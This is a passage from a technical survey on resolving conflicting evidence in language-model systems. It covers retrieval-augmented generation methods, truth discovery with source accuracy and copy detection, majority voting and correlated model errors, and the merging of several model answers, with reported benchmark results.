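Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking All Evidence*, added a separate model to look for conflicts. In their method, CARE-RAG, the main model answers from memory and is then prompted several times for a different possible answer. It then cuts the retrieved passages down to their relevant facts. A small Llama model, trained on examples labeled by DeepSeek-V3, compares the answers with these facts and outputs 1 for a conflict or 0 for none, with a written reason.

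That flag determines how the main model merges the two texts. If there is no conflict, the model relies mostly on the reference and uses its memory as support. If there is a conflict, it uses the reason given to weigh both sides and try to reconcile them, and it may report that the matter is uncertain. The flag doesn't indicate which side is right, so the main model must still make that difficult judgment.

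With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CARE-RAG answered 63.9 percent of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 59.7 for InstructRAG and 40.3 for ordinary RAG. The score fell to 61.5 without the recalled answers and to 60.3 without the conflict report. Chen and colleagues also describe a test without the step that cleans up the passages, but its scores are identical to those of the model with no references. That test apparently removed the passages themselves, so the value of cleaning them remains unknown.

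The researchers had also corrected the answer keys, because many of the expected answers were out of date or didn't fit the question. They changed between 67 and 240 answers in each dataset's sample of 1,000 questions. This was reasonable, since outdated answers penalize correct models. But according to the paper's appendix, they used the model under test to help make the corrections, which could bias the key towards that model's answers. Every method that used the model was graded against the same key, so comparisons between those methods are more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

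In *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin with two faults in ordinary RAG answers. In *parametric override*, the model ignores a specific detail in the reference and falls back on general knowledge. In *disjointed integration*, it inserts the detail in a way that breaks the answer's flow. They found one or both faults in 67.3 percent of answers to 500 questions.

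Their method, GuarantRAG, writes two answers and merges them word by word:

1. The model writes a closed-book answer, which serves as a template for structure and reasoning.
2. A specially trained copy of the model writes an answer from the references. Its training rewards the retrieved text and penalizes the model's own closed-book answer.
3. Another model splits the reference-based answer into segments with one fact each.
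4. As the original model writes the final answer, the system finds the segment most similar to the current sentence. It then shifts the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the model computes the next word, towards that segment.

The last step uses the formula:

new state = old state + γ × segment's vector

Here γ sets the strength of the push. The method chooses facts by their source, always taking them from the reference and using memory only for the form of the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the closed-book answer is sometimes right, but the training in step 2 always treats it as wrong.

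With Qwen3-14B, GuarantRAG raised the average quality score from 62.8 with ordinary RAG to 75.8 and cut the rate of unsupported claims from 30.4 to 13.2 percent. The quality score averages five measures of how closely an answer matches the expected one in wording or meaning, so it isn't a count of correct answers. Human raters scored the structure of GuarantRAG's answers at 4.72 out of 5, almost the same as closed-book answers at 4.76 and better than ordinary RAG at 4.19. Of the components tested, the limit on the length of the reference-based answer mattered most. Removing it lowered the score by 7.4 points, compared with 3.7 for the special training. Some measures of wording penalize long answers, which may explain part of the 7.4-point drop.

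GuarantRAG kept 90.3 percent of its performance when Zhao and colleagues added five irrelevant documents to five relevant ones. They didn't add false documents, and they list good search results as an assumption of the method. A false reference would be a serious problem because the method would work its claims smoothly into the answer. The researchers warn that this can hide where a fact came from and make misinformation more convincing.

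*Navigating Unreliable Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) presents MACR, a framework for resolving conflicts between a model's own knowledge and retrieved text when both may be wrong. MACR has several AI agents reason about the conflict instead of favoring a source in advance. It first assesses the available knowledge with a modified form of semantic entropy. Standard semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. It is low when nearly all the answers fall into one group, which shows that the model is consistent but can also happen when it is wrong.

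### Merging claims

For long answers, *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) merges individual claims instead of whole passages. Its references are the outputs of scientific simulators for climate, influenza and city traffic. One question is how severe a flu season will be in four US states and when it will peak.

The model first writes five closed-book answers. The system splits them into claims, removes duplicates and links each claim to the answers that support it. A claim with close links to many answers and other claims gets high confidence. The system then applies these rules:

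- It checks a claim only if confidence is below a threshold and the simulator covers the subject.
- If the simulator's output supports the claim, the claim stays and its confidence rises to 1.
- If the output contradicts the claim, the system rewrites the claim to match and sets its confidence to 1.
- If the output doesn't settle the matter, the claim keeps its wording and its old confidence.
- At the end, the system drops every claim below a second threshold and turns the rest into one answer.

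SimulRAG uses agreement among the model's own answers to choose which claims to check, and for those claims the simulator's results take precedence over the model's memory. Compared with the strongest alternative in each test, SimulRAG's answers contained 30.4 percent more true claims on average, and the share of claims that were true was 16.3 percent higher. Pooling five answers helps make the final answer more complete because each may mention something the others omit.

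Selective checking also saved a good deal of work. Checking 45 percent of the claims raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 14.1 points over checking none, and checking the rest added only 2.2 more. But agreement helped little in choosing which claims to check. When the system could check just 15 percent of them, choosing those with the least agreement beat choosing at random by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. Also considering whether the simulator could test a claim added more than agreement had in five of the six combinations of subject and model.

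The simulators also produced the benchmark's expected answers, so letting the simulator overrule the model was bound to score well. The results can't show what would happen if the simulator were wrong about the world.

### When agreement misleads

Several of these methods treat agreement between memory and the references as a sign of truth. Agreement is weaker evidence when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the reference is right 70 percent of the time and memory 60 percent, independently of each other. Both are right 42 percent of the time and both are wrong 12 percent. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, two wrong sources match one time in ten, so they agree on a wrong answer 1.2 percent of the time overall. When the sources agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.012), or about 0.97.

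The same calculation gives lower figures when errors are more likely to match:

| When both sources are wrong | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| They match one time in ten | 0.97 |
| They match half the time | 0.88 |
| They always match, because only one wrong answer is plausible | 0.78 |

If memory copies the reference, the two always agree and the answer is right 70 percent of the time, the same as with the reference alone. The last row of the table would apply to the Nobel draft if 2022 and 2023 were the only plausible years for Alain Aspect's prize.

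In the Astute RAG tests, Claude's answers with and without retrieved passages were both right on 45.4 percent of the questions and both wrong on 35.4 percent. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two wrong answers matched, so the share of agreed answers that were right could be anywhere from 56 percent, if they always matched, to 100 percent, if they never did.

If the model reads the reference before it writes down what it remembers, the recalled text is no longer independent of the reference. GenRead, COMBO, Astute RAG, CARE-RAG and SimulRAG avoid this by asking for the recalled text first. Pham Van and Tran's system shows the model the reference first, so a knowledge note that agrees with the reference may only be repeating it. The risk is considerable because most models readily accept a lone false sentence. The system also uses a trained network to judge each note, which may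 catch some of these cases.

Writing from memory first doesn't help if the training data contained the retrieved page or the same error. In the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* example, the model's memory and a web page formed a group supporting the wrong actor. The correct answer was still chosen because four other pages supported it, although web pages can also copy from each other.

Outdated facts are especially likely to produce false agreement, because the model learned from old pages that search engines can still find. Chen and colleagues illustrate CARE-RAG with the question of who is the top scorer in NBA history. Three of the five texts used as evidence, one recalled and two retrieved, name Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who held the record until LeBron James passed him. A majority vote would therefore select Abdul-Jabbar, but the only text with a date, 2023, names James.

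## Weighing outside sources that contradict each other

Database researchers studied conflicts like the one over the NBA's top scorer years before language models became common. Methods in their field, *truth discovery*, estimate which values are true when many sources conflict, such as when online shops list different authors for the same book. These methods usually have no known correct answers to check against and no stored knowledge of their own, so they rely on how the sources agree and disagree.

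The simplest systems use fixed rules. *Data Fusion* (Dong and Naumann, 2009) lists several, such as taking the most recent address, or taking a company's chief executive from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Someone has to know in advance which source to trust for each kind of fact. Majority voting doesn't require this knowledge, and it works well if the sources are about equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. Web sources often don't make their mistakes independently. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of Steve Jobs's premature obituary, which spread across many sources.

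### Weighting votes by accuracy

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, gave each source a vote with this weight:

weight = ln [nA / (1 − A)]

Here A is the source's accuracy, the share of its values that are true, and n is the number of possible false values. The source gives the true value with probability A and, if all false values are equally likely, any particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n. The source's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

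Suppose a question has ten possible false answers. A source that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 4.5, and a source that is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 2.7. If two of the weaker sources agree on an answer that the better source contradicts, their combined weight of 5.4 exceeds its 4.5. If all eleven answers were equally likely beforehand, the pair's answer now has a probability of 0.69 and the better source's answer 0.28. But if one of the pair copied the other, the copy adds no weight. The pair's total falls to 2.7, and the better source's answer becomes the most likely, with a probability of 0.79.

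The system doesn't know the accuracies at the start. It needs them to find the true values, and it needs the true values to measure the accuracies. Dong and colleagues solve this by alternating between the two:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, for example 0.8.
2. Estimate how likely it is that each pair of sources includes a copier.
3. Add up the weights for each value, with a discount for copying, and turn the totals into probabilities.
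4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the accuracies settle.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. The fourth and fifth sources copy the third, and the fifth adds another error. Majority voting gets three of the five employers wrong. The table shows how the estimated accuracies (in percent) change.

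| Source | Actual accuracy | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 52 | 79 | 97 |
| Second | 60 | 42 | 57 | 61 |
| Third | 40 | 53 | 48 | 40 |
| Fourth | 40 | 53 | 48 | 40 |
| Fifth | 20 | 53 | 31 | 21 |

The method gets all five employers right by round 4. Without step 2, it would have rated the third and fourth sources most accurate, which would have strengthened their errors. The estimates don't always settle, and the program stops if its answers start switching back and forth.

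### Recognizing copies by their mistakes

Two accurate sources will often agree without copying, because there is only one true value to agree on. Agreement on a false value is much stronger evidence of copying. If the two sources that are right 60 percent of the time are independent, they give the same false answer to only 1.6 percent of questions. If one copies 80 percent of its values from the other, they share a false answer on about 32 percent. Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 20, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.5 and each disagreement divides them by 5.

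The method still counts part of a copier's vote, because a copier may check some values or add its own. If copying is certain and the copier copies 80 percent of its values, its vote keeps a fifth of its weight. The pair in the earlier example would then total 3.2, which still loses to 4.5.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting got 71 percent of the lists right. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79 percent, discounting copies raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. Also counting similar lists as support for each other brought it to 89 percent. The most-copied stores were not especially reliable, and voting among the top ten gave the right list only 58 percent of the time.

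*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when sources copy from a good source. That does little harm until the good source gets something wrong. Deliberate deception is a bigger worry. In simulations with 25 ordinary sources, four colluding sources were enough to plant one false value if their leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80 percent of its values. Planting five false values took more than 700 colluding sources.

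### One true value or several

The voting formula assumes that each question has one true value. "Who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics?" has three, and a page that names only Alain Aspect doesn't contradict one that names only John Clauser. Database researchers call questions with one true value *single-truth* and those with several *multi-truth*. Dong and colleagues made authorship a single-truth question by treating each complete author list as one value. A list with one author missing counted as wrong, and missing authors were the most common error when the researchers used majority voting.

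Multi-truth methods judge each proposed value separately. The Latent Truth Model (LTM) jointly estimates whether each value is true and how reliable each source is. A later method, DART, also lets a source's reliability vary by subject.

All these methods start from facts already organized in tables. In 2015, Google researchers extended the idea to ordinary web pages with *Knowledge-Based Trust*. It rates a page by how many of its facts appear to be true, whereas search engines had relied on signals such as links from other pages. Software first has to extract the facts from the text, and it makes mistakes. If a page correctly dates Aspect's prize to 2022 but the software reads 2023, the page wrongly looks unreliable. The method therefore estimates extraction errors, the truth of each fact and the accuracy of each source together. The researchers applied it to 2.8 billion extracted facts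 and scored 119 million pages.

### Giving the conflict to a language model

A language model can read conflicting records directly and identify "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" as the same person. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, compared this approach with older methods on three datasets: book authors from 894 sources, film directors from 15 websites, and flight times and gates from 38 sources. A book or film could have several correct answers (multi-truth), while each flight detail had only one (single-truth).

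They wrote 16 prompts for GPT-4o mini. Half used subject-specific words, such as "book" and "seller", and half used generic words, such as "entity" and "source". Some included a worked example, and some told the model to use only values from the sources or to treat different formats of a value as the same value. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. The last two rows use the prompt that worked best for GPT-4o mini on each dataset.

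| Method | Books | Films | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.7 | 58.3 | 78.7 |
| DART | 60.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| LTM | 69.6 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, best generic prompt | 53.1 | 78.6 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, best subject-specific prompt | 78.2 | 81.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 73.9 | 81.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 33.6 |

With its best prompts, GPT-4o mini beat LTM by 8.6 points on books, 2.1 on films and 9.1 on flights. It beat DART by 18.2, 4.0 and 10.6 points respectively. These margins are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many prompts using the same data. The advantage also depended on the model. GPT-4o lost to LTM on films and flights, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did very badly on flights, finding only 22 percent of the correct values. But 77 percent of the values Claude gave were right, so it seems to have left out answers more often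 than it chose wrong ones.

It isn't clear that the models were better at judging sources. Each prompt covered a single book, film or flight, so the model couldn't learn from the rest of the data which sources were usually right. Part of the gain on flights probably came from recognizing when sources gave the same time in different formats, which the older methods had trouble doing. Memory seems to have mattered little for flights, since the best score fell only from 91.2 to 90.5 when the researchers replaced the flight numbers with meaningless codes. They didn't run a similar test on books and films, where a model is more likely to remember the answer.

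### Evidence from sources of differing credibility

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on real web pages in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They turned claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged into yes-or-no questions and searched Google for each one. Their dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 questions for which GPT-4 found pages supporting both answers. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

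Majority voting was 82.9 percent accurate on the confirmed questions, but it almost always answered "no", which was the right answer for 82.2 percent of them. Its macro-F1, which weights the yes and no answers equally, was only 49.

Describing each publisher's reputation next to its passage helped a little. With a direct prompt and expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Llama 3.1's macro-F1 on the confirmed questions rose from 63.8 to 66.5, Mistral's from 67.9 to 69.8 and Qwen 2's from 67.8 to 68.1. The paper's text gives a 10-point gain for Llama on the full set, but its results table shows a gain of at most 3 points for the same direct prompt.

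Using reputation earlier in the process often lowered scores. When the system ranked passages partly by credibility, Llama's score fell to 60.5 and Mistral's to 64.1. Ge and colleagues say the most credible publisher may not have the most relevant evidence. People found the task hard too. Four language researchers correctly answered only about half of a sample of the questions, whether or not they saw the publishers' backgrounds.

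Sources can also differ in form. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples, such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictQA, a benchmark in which a text and a knowledge graph disagree. On questions that either source could answer alone, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 87 percent of the time when both sources were correct. This fell to 52 percent when the text was false and 32 percent when the triples were false. All 12 models did worse with false triples than with false text on these questions, which suggests that they gave more weight to the short, explicit statements.

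Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models more likely to favor the provided text, often because the text gave more detail. In one case, GPT-4o used this reasoning to conclude that Nixon died in Los Angeles. The detail was not evidence of accuracy, since a language model had been instructed to write the false passages. Some of the drop in scores also came from hedging, because a model that lists both answers gets no credit for an exact match.

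The paper's remedy, XoT, has the model list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing. On the same type of question, it raised GPT-4o's exact matches from 33 to 43 percent when the triples were false but lowered them from 47 to 42 percent when the text was false. When one text and one triple disagree, there is no majority and no record of past accuracy, so the model has little besides its own memory to help it choose.

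### Dates, authority and track records

A careful reader considers who made a claim, when they made it and how they know. Models respond to a source's authority. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people and things, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

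Repetition easily overturned this preference. When the same table from one social media user appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's table. But when two users supported a table that appeared only once, the models still preferred the government's. Repeated text apparently influenced them more than the number of people supporting the table. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

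Models can also identify a useful cue without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models descriptions of disagreements between two observers, along with each observer's record of past accuracy, and then changed one feature at a time. The first column below shows how often a model could name the observer with the better record. The other columns show how many percentage points its choices shifted when each feature changed, with the sign giving the direction.

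| Model | Names the better record | Records swapped | Independence of evidence | Time of events | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |

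GPT-5.4 always correctly identified which observer had the better record, but swapping the records hardly changed its choices. Its choices depended much more on whether reports came from separate first-hand observations or repeated the same one. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended much more on the observers' records. These disagreements have no single right answer, so the table doesn't establish which model judges best, but Qwen's sensitivity to the order of the text is hard to defend. Prompts can change how models weigh evidence. In two Qwen models, adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence to an organized list of that evidence increased the influence of track records by 39 and 47 points.

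Anyone can attach a label such as "government agency" to a piece of text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the claimed origin of evidence changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing confirms that origin.

### Copies in the news

Many newspapers print the same agency stories, so copies are common in news coverage. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9 percent of 200,000 articles. They then showed four models false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented outlets. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

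| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, and it also rejected nearly all the claims when a table merely listed the same wire story as the origin of each report. Without such information, it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, although different wording doesn't make reports independent. However, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), an instruction about copying can also make a model discount evidence that isn't copied.

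A system can instead remove the copies before the model sees them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) groups related records so that duplicates can't add weight, whichever model reads them. Metales and colleagues kept one report from each group of copies in a collection of 15,084 real articles with claims inserted. Before this change, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of the false claims. Afterward, it accepted 9 percent when the copies were plain and 14 percent when a language model had reworded them. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

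Finding the copies is the hard part. A text-matching detector caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the reworded ones. A second test, which checks whether a report names any new people, places or organizations, caught most of the reworded copies but only 17 percent of the real articles that journalists had derived from a shared source. Dong and colleagues' test for shared mistakes compares facts, so rewording alone wouldn't defeat it. But it needs many facts from each source, and a search engine usually returns only a page or two from each site.

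## Merging several complete answers

Conflicting answers can also come from language models themselves. A system can send one model the same question several times and get different answers, because the model picks its words with some randomness. It can also send the question to several models. Either way, the system then has to turn the complete answers into one.

*Voting* returns the most common answer. It suits names, dates and numbers but not essays, because no two essays match. *Selection* uses a model or a scoring program to compare the answers and returns the best one unchanged. *Synthesis* applies fusion to finished answers. A model reads them all and writes a new one.

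### What a majority is worth

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In its modern form, the theorem applies when a group of advisers independently choose between two possible answers. If each adviser is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Suppose three advisers are each independently right 80 percent of the time. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 percent of the time, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. All three are wrong 0.8 percent of the time. In the remaining 48 percent of cases, the advisers visibly disagree because some are right and others are wrong.

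How the votes split matters too. When the three advisers agree, they are right 0.512 / 0.52 = 98.5 percent of the time. When two outvote one, the majority is right 0.384 / 0.48 = 80 percent of the time, which is no better than asking a single adviser. In general, if each adviser is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are:

odds = [p / (1 − p)]^(votes for the majority − votes for the minority)

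*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers the theorem from the view of a user who sees the votes but doesn't know the truth. It defines *visible dissent* as a split with at least two advisers on each side. As a panel grows, both a correct majority and visible dissent become nearly certain. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but the user sees visible dissent about 61 percent of the time.

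If each adviser is right less than 80 percent of the time, visible dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This happens at 14 advisers if each is right 70 percent of the time, and at 6 if each is right 60 percent of the time. In a large panel, each added adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, where p is the accuracy of each adviser. The threshold is 80 percent because the two factors are equal when p = 0.8.

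Disagreement among advisers is therefore normal even when voting works well, and a product that shows users every answer may make a reliable majority look doubtful. A narrow majority still warrants caution. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

Voting lowers accuracy on questions that a model usually gets wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 20 percent of the time, the majority of three samples is right 10.4 percent of the time. The samples disagree 48 percent of the time, the same rate as at 80 percent accuracy, so the amount of disagreement doesn't show whether voting is helping or hurting.

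### Errors that models share

Using different models should help, as long as they make different mistakes. The table below shows the results for three advisers, each 80 percent accurate, when they all give the same answer on some share of the questions and judge the rest independently. All figures are percentages.

| Questions on which all three always match | Majority right | Advisers disagree | Right when unanimous |
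|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 48 | 98.5 |
| Half | 84.8 | 24 | 86.3 |
| All | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |

Shared errors also make the panel's answers appear to be in closer agreement. Web pages often share errors because text is copied from one to another, but models can share errors without copying, for example because they were trained on the same texts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantial across two large collections of test results, and it was higher between more accurate models. Some of it clearly arose because the models were related, as with two Llama models that gave the same answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 percent of the time, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

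The finding about accuracy makes it harder to choose models for a panel, because the best individual models may add the least to each other. Later work suggests a similar problem in panels of models that grade answers. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli whose title, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarizes it. By a standard formula, n votes with an average correlation of r carry as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent votes. Nine votes are therefore equivalent to two independent ones when r is about 0.44.

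### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

Voting also fails when the right answer is present but in the minority. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read several solutions and pick a correct one. On problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, the original model was right 25 percent of the time with one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was right 53 percent of the time, but voting still scored 25 percent. The trained selector scored 36 percent.

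Selecting well takes some skill. On another set of mathematics problems, the untrained version of the same model scored 49 percent as a selector, well below the 63 percent from voting. After training, it scored 65 percent.

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested synthesis in *Compute as Teacher*. A model wrote eight answers to each question, then a copy of the model read them and wrote a single new answer. The copy didn't see the question, which made it harder to ignore the eight answers and solve the problem from scratch. On 500 mathematics problems, synthesis gave a different answer from voting on 5 to 7 percent of questions and was right in 82 to 86 percent of those cases. On about 1 percent of questions, it was right even though all eight answers were wrong.

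In one of those cases, the attempts contained different arithmetic mistakes in a problem about complex numbers. One had an error in a division, and another multiplied by 137 in the wrong place. The merged answer kept the correct steps and fixed the rest. Synthesis did much better with eight answers than with one, so the benefit didn't come simply from giving the model another try.

The size of the benefit is less clear. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the two models behind those figures, synthesis and voting gave different answers on 7.4 percent of questions, and synthesis was right on 81.5 percent of those. Voting could have been right on at most the other 18.5 percent, so synthesis should have scored at least 4.7 points higher overall. But in the paper's results table, synthesis scored 75 percent and voting 74, each with a standard error of 2 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods tied at 53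 percent.

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, found little synthesis when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read five answers and produce a final one. Across five sets of mathematics problems, 88 to 100 percent of the model's correct answers were copies of one of the five. Most of the rest were cases where software had failed to read a correct answer because of its format. When none of the five answers was right, the model usually copied a wrong one or produced a new wrong one.

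Toshniwal and colleagues cite this result as a reason to train models to select an answer instead. But Qi and colleagues had told their model to "identify one correct answer from the proposed candidates", so they had asked it to copy. Their finding is also similar to that of *Compute as Teacher*, where the merged answer matched the most common one on at least 92 percent of questions. Short answers leave little to combine, so even a good synthesis will usually repeat one of them.

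Synthesis has more material to combine when answers are long. Jayalath and colleagues also tested it on 500 health conversations, with GPT-4o grading the answers against criteria written by physicians. Voting was impossible because every answer was different. Synthesis scored 0.42 with Gemma, 0.44 with Qwen and 0.35 with Llama, compared with 0.37, 0.40 and 0.32 for the best selection method.

All of these methods depend on varied answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that a model answering a question several times is not told that its answers will be combined, so they are often redundant. The paper's remedy is to train the model both to produce varied answers and to combine them. Adding more answers also makes the input longer, and *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that models do worse on long inputs full of distracting material. The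 model trained by Qi and colleagues lost accuracy when it had 20 answers to read.

### Keeping the statements that recur

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, applied voting to the separate statements in long answers. Their method, ASC, takes 50 answers from one model and merges them in four steps:

1. **Split.** Software divides each answer into sentences and treats each sentence as one fact. If the question asks for a list, each item counts as a fact.
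2. **Cluster.** A small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system groups sentences whose numbers are close. For lists, it groups items with similar spelling.
3. **Filter.** The system drops every group with fewer members than a set threshold. It keeps the longest sentence from each remaining group, or the first item if the answer is a list.
4. **Summarize.** The original model writes one answer from the sentences that remain and leaves out irrelevant ones. For a list, the remaining items are the answer.

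The merged answer can be more complete than any single one. Suppose each true fact has a 40 percent chance of appearing in any one answer, and a particular false statement has a 10 percent chance. If the system takes five answers and keeps whatever appears in at least two, the chance of including each true fact rises to 66 percent, and the chance of including the false statement falls to 8 percent.

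The same rule makes a persistent mistake more likely to appear in the merged answer. If the model makes a false statement in 80 percent of its answers, that statement passes the filter 99 percent of the time.

The table shows results with ChatGPT. The first column of figures covers ambiguous questions with several correct short answers and gives the percentage of those answers that the response contained. The other two columns cover questions that ask for a list. Precision is the percentage of listed items that were correct, and recall is the percentage of correct items that the response listed.

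| Method | Short answers included | List precision | List recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 37.1 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| One answer, rare statements removed | 36.2 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| Most consistent whole answer | 39.1 | 20.7 | 19.2 |
| ASC | 44.1 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Merging, with a Wikipedia check instead of a count | 45.0 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

Removing rare statements from one answer made lists more precise but less complete. ASC improved both precision and completeness compared with a single answer. In the last row, the system kept a statement if a checking model found that at least one of five retrieved Wikipedia passages supported it. This kept many more correct items, but also so many wrong ones that the average list grew to 41 items, compared with 7 for ASC.

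Counting repetitions mattered much more for lists than for the ambiguous questions. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues kept the same number of groups but chose them at random, the score on ambiguous questions fell only from 44.1 to 42.6. That was still well above any single answer, so most of the gain came from pooling the answers. On lists, random choice cut precision from 23.0 to 11.9 percent. Length alone didn't explain the results, since picking the longest of the 50 answers scored only 37.8 on the ambiguous questions.

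ASC has some weaknesses that its scores don't measure separately. Two sentences that give different years for Alain Aspect's prize are nearly identical in meaning, so they could be put in the same group. The method would then keep the longer sentence rather than the more common one. A published example of the summarizing prompt also instructs the model to "add any missing details", which lets it insert claims that no filter has checked.

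Choosing perfectly among the statements in the same 50 answers would have captured 56.1 percent of the short answers and 40.1 percent of the list items, about twice ASC's recall on lists. ChatGPT often produced the right item, but in too few of the 50 answers for a count to distinguish it from a mistake.

### How experts rated merged answers

In *CLINB*, Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) had people compare merged answers with others while building a benchmark of real users' questions about climate change. Each question had at least three "hybrid" answers, which a person had edited with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also had one answer the model wrote alone, based on web searches, and one merged answer. The model wrote the merged answer by combining the key points from all the others and consulting their evidence to settle conflicts. If the evidence didn't settle a conflict,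 the model was to include and explain both views.

Forty researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, and 17 people who run public workshops on climate science compared the answers in pairs. The merged answer ranked first on 10.5 percent of questions, the model's own answer on 19.1 percent and a hybrid answer on 70.3 percent. Hybrid answers had an advantage because there were at least three of them for each question. It is fairer to compare the merged answer with the model's own answer, since each had only one entry, and the model's own answer ranked first almost twice as often.

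The merged answers were seldom the best, but on average they were rated about as highly as the others. They scored 1,011 on the Elo scale, where the gap between two scores predicts how often one answer beats the other, and the model's own answers scored 1,033. With that gap, the merged answers would win about 47 percent of direct comparisons. Hybrid answers edited by the researchers scored 1,007.

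Raters judged presentation, images and citations as well as knowledge, so these scores don't measure accuracy alone. The model that did the merging was also fairly weak. In a later comparison, both the automatic grader and a panel of senior climate scientists rated answers from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, above the best hybrid answers. Asking one better model may therefore help more than merging answers from a weaker one.

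Commercial products now offer panels of models. Perplexity's Model Council sends a question to several models, and another model combines their answers and points out where they differ. Microsoft's Researcher assistant has a similar feature, also called Model Council. In Researcher's Critique feature, one model drafts a report and another reviews it, which is closer to editing than to merging. The studies described here tested research systems, not these products, but the mathematics of shared errors applies to any panel.

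### Conflicts that vanish before the merge

A model that merges answers can only compare what those answers contain. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a lead agent assigns documents to worker agents and writes a report from what they send back. The researchers planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, such as two different revenue figures for the same company in the same year. A good report would flag each conflict.

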